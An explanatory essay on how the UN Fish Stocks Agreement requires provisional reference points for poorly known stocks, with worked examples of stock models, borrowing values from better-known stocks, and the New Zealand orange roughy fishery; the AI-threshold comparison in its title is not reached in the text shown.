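# Provisional reference points for fish stocks with poor or absent data, and whether AI capability thresholds could start the same way

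## What the treaty requires when information is poor or absent

The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995) is a treaty on managing straddling stocks, which live partly in a coastal state's zone and partly in the high seas beside it, and highly migratory stocks such as tuna. States negotiated it between 1993 and 1995, and it entered into force on 11 December 2001. Its second annex covers reference points, which are agreed values of stock size or fishing pressure that managers use to judge a fishery and that trigger agreed action. Scientists often lack the data to calculate these values. In that case, the annex requires states to set provisional ones anyway and to monitor the fishery closely so that they can correct the values later.

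### How scientists assess a stock

A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a single unit. To assess it, scientists estimate how large it is, how fast fishing removes fish and how fast the population replaces them. They cannot count the fish directly, so they fit a mathematical model to catch records, research surveys and samples of the age or length of landed fish.

The example used here is an invented stock that would weigh 10,000 tonnes if nobody fished it. That weight is its unfished biomass, B0, and its weight at any moment is its biomass, B. Fishing mortality, F, is the rate at which fish die from fishing. Natural mortality, M, is the rate at which they die from predation, disease and all other causes. Total mortality is the sum of the two, as in *The development and diversity of reference points*, a 1995 review from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).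 Both rates act continuously on the fish still alive, so a rate of 0.2 a year does not mean that 20% of the fish die in a year. With M at 0.2 a year and no fishing, about 18% die within the year (1 − e^−0.2). With F at 0.2 as well, the share is 33% rather than 36%, because fish that die from one cause are no longer there to die from the other.

Growth and young fish replace the dead. In the simplest common model, the logistic or Schaefer model, the yearly surplus over what the stock needs to hold its size is

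surplus = r × B × (1 − B/B0)

where r is the growth rate of a very small, uncrowded population. With r at 0.4, the surplus is zero at 10,000 tonnes, 640 tonnes at 8,000, 1,000 tonnes at 5,000, and 640 again at 2,000. Boats can take the surplus every year without shrinking the stock. Its peak of 1,000 tonnes is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that the stock can support indefinitely. The biomass that goes with it, BMSY, is 5,000 tonnes, and the matching fishing mortality, FMSY, is 1,000 divided by 5,000, or 0.2. If boats hold F constant for many years, the biomass settles at B0 × (1 − F/r):

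| F per year | Biomass in the long run (tonnes) | Catch per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7,500 | 750 |
| 0.15 | 6,250 | 938 |
| 0.20 (FMSY) | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.30 | 2,500 | 750 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Real stocks do not settle. According to ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), natural variation from one year to the next can outweigh the effect of fishing, and MSY is only a long-term average. (ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, is the scientific body that advises on catches in the Northeast Atlantic.)

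A limit reference point is a boundary that the stock should have a very low risk of crossing. Managers of the invented stock might set it at a common default, a fifth of B0 (2,000 tonnes), because below that too few adults may remain to replenish the stock. A target reference point is the level that managers aim for on average. They might choose an F of 0.15, which gives up about 6% of the maximum catch and leaves a quarter more fish in the sea.

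A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that uses these numbers and data on the stock to set a catch limit. For example, a rule could set F at 0.15 when the biomass, B, is at least 4,000 tonnes, reduce it to 0.15 × B/4,000 when the biomass is between 2,000 and 4,000 tonnes, and stop fishing below 2,000. If a survey puts the stock at 3,000 tonnes, F drops to about 0.11 and the catch to about 340 tonnes. The surplus at that size is 840 tonnes, so the stock grows by about 500 tonnes in the year. ICES uses a similar rule for its well-assessed, long-lived stocks, but it sets F at FMSY when the stock is at or above the upper threshold, and it counts only the spawning fish. When the stock is below the lower limit, ICES advises a catch that would still let it recover above that limit within the year, or zero if no catch would.

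### Paragraph 6, sentence by sentence

Every figure in the example came from B0, r and the current biomass, but scientists may have none of these for a poorly known stock. Under the first sentence of paragraph 6 of Annex II, "provisional reference points shall be set" when information for determining reference points is "poor or absent".

Article 6(2) contains the principle behind this requirement. States must be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate, and they may not use missing science as a reason to postpone measures. Paragraph 6 of the annex applies the principle by requiring states to set a number. Article 6(3)(b) requires them to determine reference points for each stock and the action to take if a fishery exceeds them. Under paragraph 4 of the annex, the points trigger action that the parties have agreed beforehand. Under Article 6(4), states must act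 when a fishery approaches a reference point and again, "without delay", once it has passed it. None of these provisions exempts provisional points. If 2,000 tonnes is only a guess at the right limit for the invented stock and the biomass falls to 1,900, states must still make the agreed cut.

FAO concluded from the record of past fisheries management that a clear and indisputable basis for action matters more than a claim to precision, which favours setting a provisional number even when it is a guess. However, FAO's *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research*, a review from the same period, warns that scarce data widen the error on the current state of the stock, the target and the limit until nobody can tell the three apart. If the estimate for the invented stock is 4,000 tonnes and could be wrong by up to half in either direction, the true figure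 could be as low as 2,000 tonnes, which is the limit, or as high as 6,000, which is very nearly the target. This is a stronger argument against systems with several steps than against one cautious limit, because fewer points need less precision. The treaty leaves room for a single limit, because paragraph 2 says only that both a limit and a target "should" be used, and paragraph 6 does not specify which of the two a provisional point must be.

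Under the second sentence, provisional points "may be established by analogy to similar and better-known stocks". Analogy is optional, but it is the only method the drafters named. The rules of thumb now in wide use, such as a limit at a fixed fraction of B0, came from scientific practice. FAO's review of precaution, for example, suggested that without data, F should never exceed a quarter of natural mortality, which would be 0.05 for the invented stock. The treaty contains no such figure but doesn't rule one out, since paragraph 1 requires only an estimated value from an agreed scientific procedure.

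Managers can borrow rates and ratios by analogy, but not tonnages. Suppose they know only a second stock's catches, and the invented stock is its nearest well-studied relative. They can borrow the FMSY of 0.2 and the limit at a fifth of B0, but not the figure of 2,000 tonnes, because they don't know the second stock's size. The borrowed rate may also be badly wrong. If the second stock grows half as fast, with r at 0.2, its true FMSY is 0.1, and boats that fish it steadily at 0.2 will, in the model, drive it towards zero. Borrowing is also in tension with Article 6(3)(b) and paragraph 3, which require reference points to be specific to the stock and to reflect its reproductive capacity and resilience. A borrowed value is specific only in that somebody chose it for that stock, but the provisions are compatible if the value is temporary.

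The third sentence therefore says that the fishery "shall be subject to enhanced monitoring", with the stated purpose of revising the provisional points as better information arrives. Article 6(5) uses the same phrase for stocks whose status is of concern, whereas here a lack of information is enough, even if nothing suggests that the stock is in trouble. The agreement does not define "enhanced". Annex I already obliges states to collect catch and effort series, discard statistics and fishing positions for fisheries under the agreement, so the word should mean something beyond that list, such as a new survey.

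In practice the extra data may not come. One core principle of ICES's work on data-limited stocks, those without a full quantitative assessment, is to make no requests for new data collection (Amorim, Balestri and colleagues, 2023, *Eleventh Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history*). This principle binds the scientists who design the methods, and governments that signed the treaty still have their own duty to monitor. The push for better data therefore has to come from someone other than those scientists.

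### How strict a provisional value has to be

Paragraphs 5 and 7 narrow the range of values that states may choose. Paragraph 5 requires the risk of crossing a limit to be "very low" but gives no figure, and fisheries bodies have set their own. ICES uses a 5% chance of falling below the biomass limit. FAO's *Use of reference points for stock status classification* (2026), which compares practice around the world, reports 2% for the stricter of New Zealand's two limits and 10% for the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission's limit.

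Under paragraph 7, states should regard FMSY as "a minimum standard for limit reference points". A limit on fishing may therefore be stricter than FMSY but should not be looser. Fishery commissions in the 1960s and 1970s had instead used MSY as a target. Errors made MSY a problematic target. FAO judged that estimates of the fishing effort that yields MSY were seldom accurate to within 20%, and its review of precaution added that a fishery aiming exactly at a target will overshoot it half the time.

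Fishing too hard does more harm than fishing too lightly. In the table above, an F of 0.1 and an F of 0.3 both give 750 tonnes a year, but the first leaves 7,500 tonnes in the sea and the second 2,500, not far above the limit. A fishery that has set F too low can raise its catch next year, while one that has set it too high must cut its catch and wait for the stock to recover. Caution also sacrifices fairly little catch. In modelling that FAO cites, with 600 combinations of growth, mortality and similar traits, fishing at 75% of FMSY still produced on average about 95 to 99% of MSY.

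For a poorly known stock, nobody knows FMSY either. A provisional limit on fishing then amounts to a guess at FMSY, and a low guess fits the paragraph best because guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low.

### The legal force of an annex called "guidelines"

The United Nations text gives governments little basis for treating Annex II as optional, although the annex's title begins with "Guidelines". Article 48 makes the annexes an integral part of the agreement, and Article 6(3)(b) requires states to apply the guidelines. Article 42 forbids reservations, so a state cannot join the agreement and opt out of the annex. Article 3 applies Article 6 to shared stocks inside national waters as well as on the high seas.

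The annex's verbs also differ in strength. "Should" applies to the use of two kinds of reference point, to fitting the points to the stock and to treating FMSY as the minimum standard. "Shall" applies to setting provisional points and to enhanced monitoring, while "may" applies to setting provisional points by analogy. This variation within seven short paragraphs looks deliberate, and it makes the duty to set provisional points one of the firmest in the annex.

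The duty is weaker on where to set the provisional reference point. A state that set a provisional limit at 5% of B0 would satisfy the first sentence of paragraph 6. To argue that the number was unlawful, an opponent would have to rely on "very low" risk or on the "should" in paragraph 7. Official commentary does not settle the point. Swan's *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, a UN guide of November 2024 that disclaims any authoritative interpretation, uses "must" for the duties in Article 6 but refers only to "the need" to set provisional points.

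According to Swan, regional fisheries organisations, the bodies through which states manage shared stocks, report that they set provisional reference points. But FAO found that, thirty years after the treaty's adoption, the Atlantic and Indian Ocean tuna commissions have yet to formally introduce limits for most of their stocks. The Indian Ocean commission's interim limits for tunas and swordfish allow a fishing mortality of 1.4 to 1.5 times FMSY. For the invented stock, that would be an F of about 0.3, which is much too high to meet the minimum standard in paragraph 7. States are legally bound to set a reference point, but they still largely negotiate its value.

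States could tighten the annex without writing a new treaty. Article 48 lets them revise it on scientific and technical grounds. If a meeting of the parties adopts a revision by consensus, it can take effect the same day. Without consensus, they have to use Article 45. At least half the parties must then support a request for an amendment conference within six months. An amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the parties ratify it, and it binds only those that have ratified. A single objector can therefore force a proposed default value or review deadline through this slower procedure. When Swan summarised the annex in 2024, it still had its seven paragraphs from 1995.

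### What the text leaves open

Under the treaty, nobody has the job of deciding whether information is "poor". Article 6 addresses states in general, and Article 9 requires states that set up a regional organisation only to agree on how it will obtain scientific advice. A member that wants high catches can argue that the data are good enough to support a generous figure, or that they are too poor for any figure to be relied on. Good information is hard to distinguish from poor even among well-studied stocks. According to FAO, of 77 stocks in ICES's best-documented category, only 14% had a biomass limit that scientists estimated directly from the relation between spawners and young fish. The most common method, used for 41%, was to set the limit at the lowest spawning biomass on record.

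The treaty gives no test for whether two stocks are "similar". Paragraph 3 lists traits that a reference point should reflect, including reproductive capacity, resilience, the character of the fishery and other causes of death. These would be reasonable criteria, but two stocks can match on some and differ on others, and the treaty doesn't rank the traits.

The treaty also sets no default value for when the parties do not agree on one. A court or tribunal hearing a dispute may prescribe provisional measures under Article 31 to prevent damage to a stock, but it would have no number from the treaty to apply. Some countries have set their own defaults. According to FAO, provisional guidance from Canada's fisheries department sets the limit at 40% of the target biomass where no agreed procedure exists.

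The treaty also sets no date for revising provisional reference points. Paragraph 6 calls for revision when information improves, so a fishery that yields no better information can keep its provisional values indefinitely. Article 6(6), on new fisheries, has the same weakness, since its cautious measures stay in force until the data allow an assessment. ICES assumes that its own MSY reference points, which rest on far more data, remain useful for up to 5 to 10 years, because prey, predators and climate all change. FAO's review of precaution likewise called for periodic reassessment of every reference point and warned against "chiselling them in marble", as the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention had done with MSY.

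### How many stocks are poorly known

In the Northeast Atlantic, ICES in effect decides which stocks count as poorly known. Since 2012 it has sorted the stocks on which it advises into six categories according to the data available. In the 2022 version they run as follows:

| Category | What scientists have to work with |
|---|---|
| 1 | A full quantitative assessment with forecasts |
| 2 | An assessment and forecast that ICES treats as a guide to trends, or a simpler production model |
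| 3 | A survey or other index that reliably shows trends |
| 4 | A catch series long enough to approximate MSY, or, for Norway lobster, information from which to infer abundance |
| 5 | Landings only, or a short run of catches |
| 6 | Negligible landings, or small amounts caught alongside other species |

ICES calls categories 3 to 6 data-limited. If the invented stock were in category 3, its managers might know that it had shrunk by a third, but not that it had gone from 6,000 tonnes to 4,000. In category 5, they might know only that boats landed 900 tonnes last year. That catch could come from a healthy stock of 6,000 tonnes fished at an F of 0.15 or a depleted one of 3,000 tonnes fished at an F of 0.3.

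The overall share of such stocks has hardly changed in a decade. ICES (2016) reported that over 60% of 260 stocks lacked the data for a full assessment. Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*, classed around 60% of more than 260 stocks as data-limited. Their count includes category 2, so the share under the stricter definition is somewhat lower.

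ICES gave its first quantitative advice on data-limited stocks in 2012, seventeen years after the treaty's adoption, and by its own count added 68 such stocks to its advice that year. Amorim and colleagues report that category 1 has since grown and categories 5 and 6 have shrunk. With new methods, up to 74% of stocks are eligible for advice based on MSY, compared with 35% in 2012. At least a quarter still receive only precautionary advice.

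Most of the world's fish stocks lack adequate data for a conventional assessment, according to ICES's *Developing methods to assess data-limited fish stocks* (2020). FAO's regular review of world stocks covered 146 in 1974 and about 500 by 2012. It now covers more than 2,600, from 998 species, and FAO sorts them into three tiers by the information available on them. Tier 1 stocks have analytical assessments of both biomass and fishing pressure. Tier 2 stocks have biomass estimates or production models but less information on fishing pressure. Tier 3 stocks have limited data or purely qualitative assessments.

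A stock's tier affects how FAO classifies it. FAO classes a stock as overfished below 0.8 times BMSY, as maximally sustainably fished between 0.8 and 1.2, and as underfished above that, but it allows the last label only in tier 1. At 6,250 tonnes, or 1.25 times BMSY, the invented stock would count as underfished if scientists had assessed it fully. With less information, the same stock could rank no higher than maximally sustainably fished. In tier 3, the classification may depend on how experts describe the stock. FAO classes a stock they call "possibly depleted" as overfished, and one they call "possibly sustainable" as maximally sustainably fished. For the southern Indian Ocean, where managers are still working out their reference points, FAO recommends a separate label of "status uncertain" for stocks that cannot be classified from the evidence.

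## Borrowing values from similar, better-known stocks

Annex II names analogy as a way to set a provisional reference point but gives no procedure for it. Fisheries scientists have developed several procedures, all of which apply a value from a stock with enough data for a full assessment (the donor) to a stock without enough (the recipient). The donor can be another population of the same species, a related species, or an unrelated species that the same boats catch.

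### How an analogy works

The right donor stock depends on which quantity scientists want to borrow. Two species caught in the same net may have a similar fishing history but little else in common. Populations of one species in different oceans may have the same lifespan but live at very different densities. The table lists five quantities that can be borrowed. Steepness, the least familiar, is the share of normal recruitment (the yearly supply of young fish) that a stock still produces when it has shrunk to a fifth of its unfished size.

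| Quantity | What the stocks need to have in common | Evidence of a bad match |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Temperature, food supply | Fish much larger or smaller for their age |
| Natural mortality | Lifespan, predators | Fish far older than the donor's oldest |
| Density | Habitat, past fishing | A survey or tagging result |
| Harvest rate | Productivity | Decline at a supposedly safe rate |
| Steepness | Breeding biology, survival of young | Few young fish once the stock is small |

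A borrowed value is less certain for the recipient than it was for the donor, because the two stocks differ by an unknown amount. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that cannot fall below zero, the variances add up:

σ²(recipient) = σ²(donor) + σ²(between stocks)

Suppose the better-known stock (the donor) has an estimated natural mortality, M, of 0.2 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale, which gives a 95% range of 0.16 to 0.24. If M varies between similar stocks with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the same scale, the range for the data-poor stock is 0.09 to 0.45. Scientists need several donors to estimate that variation.

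Before using the value, they should also write down what evidence would overturn it. A few hundred fish may be enough to check a borrowed value for growth or lifespan. Steepness can be checked only after the stock has become small, so a bad match can go unnoticed until the stock has been harmed.

### The Robin Hood approach

If a fleet spends twice as many hours trawling, fishing mortality should rise for everything it catches. Punt, Smith and Smith (2011), in *Among-stock comparisons for improving stock assessments of data-poor stocks*, used this link to assess nine stocks in Australia's southern and eastern scalefish and shark fishery together. They called the method the Robin Hood approach because it takes information from data-rich stocks and gives it to data-poor ones. It has four steps:

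1. Scientists build a population model for each species and fit all the models at once, each to its own data.
2. For each species, they divide the fishing mortality, F, in each year by its average over the whole period. They compare these relative trends because a net may catch a much larger share of one species than of another.
3. They add a penalty to the fit when one species' trend departs from the others'. They can add similar penalties for the length at which half the fish are caught and for good and bad years of recruitment.
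4. The computer finds the values that best satisfy the data and the penalties together. A species with long records stays close to its own data, while one with few records follows the shared trend.

For example, suppose F for a well-studied species rose from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 over three years. Those values are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times their average. If a poorly known species had an average F of 0.04, the method would pull its yearly values towards 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The method borrows the trend from the well-studied species, so the level of F still has to come from the poorly known species' own data.

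Punt and colleagues found that the joint fit hardly changed the results for data-rich stocks but could change those for data-poor stocks qualitatively. *Reconciling approaches to the assessment and management of data-poor species and fisheries* (Smith, Punt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with eastern gemfish as the donor and ocean perch and mirror dory as recipients. The ocean perch stock appeared to be declining when assessed on its own sparse data, but recovering when the assessment used the borrowed trend. A steep decline would have required a sharp rise in fishing, and the gemfish data showed no such rise.

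This does not show that ocean perch were recovering, because nobody had an independent count to check either result against. If boats had moved onto perch grounds, or had begun to keep perch they once avoided, F would have risen for perch alone and the borrowed trend would have hidden a real decline. The method is therefore safest where boats cannot easily choose between the species.

Smith and colleagues also describe borrowing values between stocks of the same species. Gummy sharks off southern Australia form three stocks, and only the one in Bass Strait has a long record of fishing and monitoring. Scientists at first applied its natural mortality and productivity to the stocks off Tasmania and South Australia as fixed numbers, with no uncertainty. As a result, the biomass estimates for the two poorly known stocks appeared more certain than the estimate for Bass Strait. Later assessments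 fitted all three stocks together with shared parameters, so the uncertainty in those parameters was included in the estimates for every stock.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between copying a value from another stock and estimating each stock's value separately. It treats the stocks' values as draws from a common distribution and pulls poorly measured ones towards the group's average. *Poor-data and data-poor species stock assessment using a Bayesian hierarchical approach* (2011) applied such a model to a group of hammerhead sharks, so that the species with little data could "borrow strength" from the others.

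### Predicting traits from related species

Many poorly known stocks have no well-studied neighbour in the same fishery. For these, scientists can use FishLife, a software package that grew out of a 2017 paper by Thorson, Munch and colleagues, *Predicting life history parameters for all fishes worldwide*. According to its documentation, FishLife predicts traits such as growth and natural mortality for more than 30,000 fishes.

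The model starts with published records of body size, growth, age at maturity and mortality. It groups species by genus and family. Each genus is modeled as its family's average plus a deviation, and each species as its genus's average plus a further deviation. For a species without records, the model predicts the average for its nearest recorded relatives. The range around that prediction is wider if those relatives are only in the same family than if they are in the same genus.

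The model also estimates how traits vary together. NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency, attributes this pattern to a trade-off between growth, reproduction and survival. A guppy breeds early and dies young, while some rockfish do not spawn for decades and live for 100 years. One measured trait therefore helps predict the rest. If a biologist knows only that a species matures at age 25, the model will predict that its natural mortality is probably low. According to the FishLife project page, a 2020 version added predictions of how recruitment responds to stock size and of the intrinsic growth rate, r.

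Users can update a prediction with data on the species itself. Suppose data on related species give an M of 0.2 and a small sample from the stock gives 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. Because the two are equally precise, the combined estimate is their geometric mean, 0.14, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.25. A larger sample with the same result would move the estimate closer to 0.1. The borrowed value loses influence as data accumulate, as the treaty requires of a provisional reference point. The weakness is that an unusual species with no data of its own gets a prediction typical of its family.

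### Transferring density by habitat area

None of these traits gives a tonnage, so managers who need a catch limit also have to borrow a density. This works best for animals whose habitat scientists can map. Norway lobsters live in burrows in mud, and according to ICES's *Nephrops in Subarea VII* (2022), the distribution of suitable sediment defines where the species occurs. On surveyed grounds, scientists tow a television camera over the seabed and count the burrows. For a ground without a survey, they can use the density from another ground:

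catch limit = habitat area × density × mean weight × harvest rate

A hypothetical ground with 1,000 square kilometres of mud can borrow its burrow density from the Porcupine Bank, west of Ireland, which had 0.17 burrows per square metre in 2025. At that density, and with one lobster per burrow, the ground holds 170 million lobsters. If they weigh 30 grams each, the stock is 5,100 tonnes, and a harvest rate of 5% gives a limit of 255 tonnes, or 1.5 tonnes per million lobsters. The ICES advice for the Porcupine Bank in 2026 is 1,750 to 2,169 tonnes from about 1,220 million lobsters, or 1.4 to 1.8 tonnes per million.

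The true density may be half the borrowed one, or half as much again:

| True density (per m²) | True stock (tonnes) | Correct limit at 5% (tonnes) | Share of the stock that 255 tonnes removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 2,550 | 128 | 10% |
| 0.170 | 5,100 | 255 | 5% |
| 0.255 | 7,650 | 383 | 3.3% |

The limit is proportional to the density, and any error in the density multiplies with errors in the other borrowed values. If density, weight and harvest rate are each 25% too high, the limit is almost double what it should be.

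A borrowed value can be wrong by more than half. On the Labadie, Jones and Cockburn Banks, south of Ireland, scientists counted 0.44 burrows per square metre in 2017, 0.27 in 2018, 0.06 in 2019 and 0.10 in 2020. A manager who used the 2017 figure for the same ground in 2019 would have set the limit about seven times too high. An average over several years and grounds is a much better value to borrow than the result of one recent survey.

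For Antarctic toothfish, scientists adjust the density to local conditions. CCAMLR (2024), the commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, estimates the biomass of a poorly known area, x, from a well-assessed reference area, r:

B(x) = B(r) × [A(x)/A(r)] × [C(x)/C(r)]

Here A is the area of seabed between 600 and 1,800 metres deep, and C is the median catch per kilometre of fishing line. If the reference area holds 50,000 tonnes, and the new area is a tenth as large and yields half the catch per kilometre, the estimate is 2,500 tonnes. CCAMLR then applies a harvest rate of 4%, which gives 100 tonnes. The catch rates correct for a difference in fish density only if the lines catch fish equally well in both places.

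CCAMLR also restricts changes in a catch limit to 20% a year in either direction. In research block 486_3, the borrowed biomass estimate for 2025 was 2,162 tonnes, and 4% of that is 86 tonnes. The previous limit was 42 tonnes, so the new one could rise only to 50. If the true biomass were half the estimate, the formula would give 43 tonnes, and the cap would have prevented most of the error. But the cap would only delay the error, because with the same estimate every year, the limit would reach 86 tonnes in the fourth year.

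Meanwhile, the vessels collect data that can replace the borrowed figure. They must tag and release 3 to 5 toothfish for every tonne they catch. If few of the fish they later catch are tagged, the stock is large. CCAMLR's formula multiplies the season's catch by the number of tagged fish available plus one, and divides by the number recaptured plus one. With 150 tagged fish in the water, a catch of 40 tonnes and two recaptures, the estimate is about 2,000 tonnes. With five recaptures, it is about 1,000. Because a few recaptures change the estimate so much, CCAMLR relies on the tags only after at least three recaptures a year in two of the last three years. For 2025, CCAMLR based the limits on tagging in seven blocks and on the borrowed estimate in three. In five more, which had few recaptures and falling catch rates, it cut the limit by 20%.

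### Orange roughy in New Zealand

Orange roughy live on underwater hills and slopes, mostly 700 to 1,500 metres down, and gather in dense schools to spawn. Commercial fishing for them began in New Zealand in 1979, when nobody knew how long they lived. Estimates at the time suggested a maximum age of about 30 years, according to the New Zealand Prime Minister's chief science adviser.

Scientists had to choose a natural mortality before anyone had studied the fish's age. Annala, Clark and colleagues, who wrote a history of the fishery, report that scientists chose 0.10 a year and thought it cautious, because the common value for fish of the continental shelf was 0.2. They then calculated the sustainable catch with a formula from 1971:

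MSY = 0.5 × M × B0

The formula follows if BMSY is half of B0 and FMSY equals M. For the invented stock in the previous section, with an M of 0.2 and a B0 of 10,000 tonnes, it gives the correct 1,000 tonnes. For orange roughy on the Chatham Rise, the largest fishing ground, both inputs were too high. Trawl surveys put B0 at 935,000 tonnes in 1986, which gave a sustainable catch of 46,750 tonnes. The assessments then changed as follows:

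| Fishing year ending | M | Estimated B0 (tonnes) | Estimated yield (tonnes) | Catch limit (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.10 | 935,000 | 46,750 | 29,865 | 30,075 |
| 1988 | 0.10 | 407,000 | 20,350 | 38,065 | 24,214 |
| 1989 | 0.05 | 389,000 | 8,000 | 38,300 | 32,785 |
| 1991 | 0.05 | 383,000 | 2,200 | 23,787 | 20,621 |
| 1993 | 0.04 | 411,000 | 3,300 | 14,300 | 14,000 |
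| 1995 | 0.045 | 416,000 | 3,700 | 8,000 | 8,100 |

The estimate of B0 more than halved in 1988, when scientists stopped correcting the survey results for the height of the schools. The estimate of M halved the next year, after the first ageing studies. Annala and colleagues attribute the fall in the yield from 20,350 to 8,000 tonnes to a new method, which calculated the catch from the biomass still in the sea. But the old formula with the new M would also have given less than 10,000 tonnes, so the borrowed mortality mattered about as much as the error in biomass.

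The ageing studies found that orange roughy live for more than 100 years and mature at about 30. In earlier assessments, scientists had assumed that the fish matured at five or six. Annala and colleagues put the sustainable catch at 1 to 2% of B0 a year, whereas the formula had allowed 5% with an M of 0.10. Scientists had halved the M used for shelf fish as a safety margin, but the true M for orange roughy was less than a quarter of the shelf-fish value.

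From 1985 to 1990, boats took about 179,000 tonnes from the area, more than 40% of the later estimate of B0. The true figure was probably higher. PMCSA reports that nets lost fish at sea and that official catch figures for those years may have been too low by as much as half.

The borrowed mortality only partly explains this. Managers at first deliberately allowed catches above the sustainable level to fish the stock down to BMSY, and they were slow to respond to new estimates. In 1991 the catch limit was still more than ten times the estimated yield. The data for a better value of M had also existed for years. According to Fisheries New Zealand's *Introduction* (2025) to its orange roughy assessments, the current default M of 0.045 comes from fish that a research survey collected in 1984, five years before the assessments abandoned 0.10.

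A smaller fishery at East Cape shows that a good value for M is not enough. Fishing began there in 1994, and scientists used 0.045 for M from the start. But they estimated the biomass from a single egg survey, and in 1996 they put B0 at 47,000 tonnes. By 2000, commercial catch rates pointed to 18,600 tonnes, and the estimated yield had dropped from 2,400 tonnes to 130. Managers cut the catch limit from 2,000 tonnes to 200 the next year.

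The 2001 assessment put the northeastern stock on the Chatham Rise at about 45% of B0, and managers raised its catch limit from 4,950 to 7,000 tonnes. Annala and colleagues, who included ministry officials and an industry representative, concluded that the stock had apparently stayed near or above its target. But *2026 Independent International Review of Orange Roughy Stock Assessment Modelling* (Burch, Dorn and Martell, 2026) reports that models of the 1990s and early 2000s predicted a strong recovery that later echo-sounder surveys did not find.

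According to Deepwater Group's *Orange Roughy* (2025), three New Zealand orange roughy fisheries were certified as sustainable in 2016 and again in 2022, but the industry suspended one of them, on the East and South Chatham Rise, from the scheme in October 2023. In *Stock assessment of Chatham Rise orange roughy in 2025*, Dunn, Datta and Doonan (2025) put the stock there at 8 to 18% of B0. The range is wide because two echo-sounder frequencies gave different results, and they could not find out why.

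The catch limit for the East and South Chatham Rise then fell from 2,755 tonnes to 324, as the industry body Seafood New Zealand reported. In June 2026 the government also closed key spawning areas for six weeks, and it will repeat the closure every year, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Proposed spawning area closure to orange roughy fishing* (2026). Burch and colleagues put a generation of orange roughy at about 41 years, so the fishery has existed for little more than one generation. The effects of a mistake made in its first decade can therefore last longer than the careers of the people who made it.

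### Testing whether two stocks are similar

The easiest test is to measure one trait in the recipient that should match the donor's. For orange roughy, that trait was maximum age. With a natural mortality rate (M) of 0.2 per year, only about two fish in a billion would survive for 100 years, compared with one in 22,000 at 0.10 and about one in 90 at 0.045. Finding a few fish confirmed to be at least 100 years old in an ordinary sample would have ruled out the shelf fish as donors.

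Burch and colleagues recommend a formula that turns this test into an estimate: M = 5.4 divided by the maximum age, with a standard deviation of 0.31 on the log scale. The 30-year lifespan that people once assumed gives 0.18, close to the value for shelf fish, while 150 years gives 0.036, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.07. The analogy with shelf fish was reasonable for the assumed lifespan, but nobody had confirmed that lifespan. Scientists read ages from growth rings in the ear bones, and these readings can also be wrong. Fisheries New Zealand reports that reviewers in 2005 and 2006 found biases in them and advised against using any age data until scientists had corrected the biases.

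Even stocks of the same species differ. Fisheries New Zealand puts the age at maturity of orange roughy at 23 years on the Challenger Plateau and 31.5 on the Ritchie Bank. Females grow to an average maximum of 35 centimetres on the Challenger Plateau and 39 off the middle of the east coast. A lightly fished population in the Bay of Plenty gave an M of 0.037, against 0.045 on the Chatham Rise. These differences are large enough to matter for a catch limit but much smaller than the fourfold error from using shelf fish. Another stock of the same species is usually the better source for rates such as M, but, as East Cape showed, knowing the species helps very little in estimating biomass.

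Scientists can also test the whole procedure on stocks they already know well. They hide the data for one stock, predict its values from the others, compare the predictions with the true values, and repeat this for every stock. If the 95% ranges contain the true value much less often than 95% of the time, the ranges are too narrow. The test does not show how well the procedure works for stocks unlike any in the set.

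### Are well-studied stocks good donors?

Assessments cost money, so governments pay for them where the catch is valuable, and the stocks that get studied are not a random sample. Smith and colleagues accept that some low-value species may never have enough data for a full assessment. Fast-growing stocks can also support a large fishery for decades and leave a long record, while a slow-growing one may collapse before anyone has studied it. If so, well-studied stocks will on average be more productive than the stocks that lack data, and harvest rates borrowed from them will be too high.

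Suppose half of all stocks are fast-growing, with the invented stock's FMSY of 0.2, and half are slow-growing, with an FMSY of 0.1. The true average is 0.15. If four in five studied stocks are fast-growing, the average among donors is 0.18, and a slow-growing stock given that value would be fished at almost twice its FMSY. Correcting the bias would lower the borrowed rate to 0.15, still 50% above the slow-growing stock's FMSY, so using an average does more harm in this example than the bias in the sample.

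One way to account for differences between well-studied and poorly studied stocks is to match them on traits. If slow growth makes a stock both unproductive and unlikely to be studied, a model that includes growth can correct for it. This is the argument for using FishLife instead of a plain average, but it depends on somebody having measured the trait. The Robin Hood approach avoids part of the problem because it borrows the trend in fishing. However, the stocks it borrows from are still likely to be the species that boats target, and boats may follow those species away from the others.

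Managers can also borrow a value from the cautious end of the range. In the example, they would use an F of 0.1 for every stock. Slow stocks would then yield their maximum and fast ones a quarter less than theirs, which seems acceptable when nobody can tell the two kinds apart.

Past failures also add variety to the stocks from which values can be borrowed. Annala and colleagues suggest managing new fisheries for black oreo, smooth oreo and black cardinalfish like those for orange roughy, because all three species are similarly long-lived and unproductive. They also cite an analysis of 77 underwater hills and seamounts, which found that physical features help to predict how many orange roughy an unfished hill holds. Australian scientists take their starting estimate of natural mortality (M) for orange roughy from New Zealand, but let the model adjust it and include the uncertainty in the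 result. New Zealand fixes M in several assessments, and Burch and colleagues criticise the country for reporting too narrow a range of uncertainty.

Borrowing from better stocks cannot make up for a lack of data on the stock being assessed. For New Zealand's poorly known orange roughy stocks, including East Cape, Burch and colleagues advise against using the full assessment model, because its output would mostly reflect the borrowed assumptions and look more precise than it is. They recommend simpler models, possibly combined with hierarchical ones, and acoustic surveys to measure the number of fish.

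## Default fractions and multipliers for stocks of any kind

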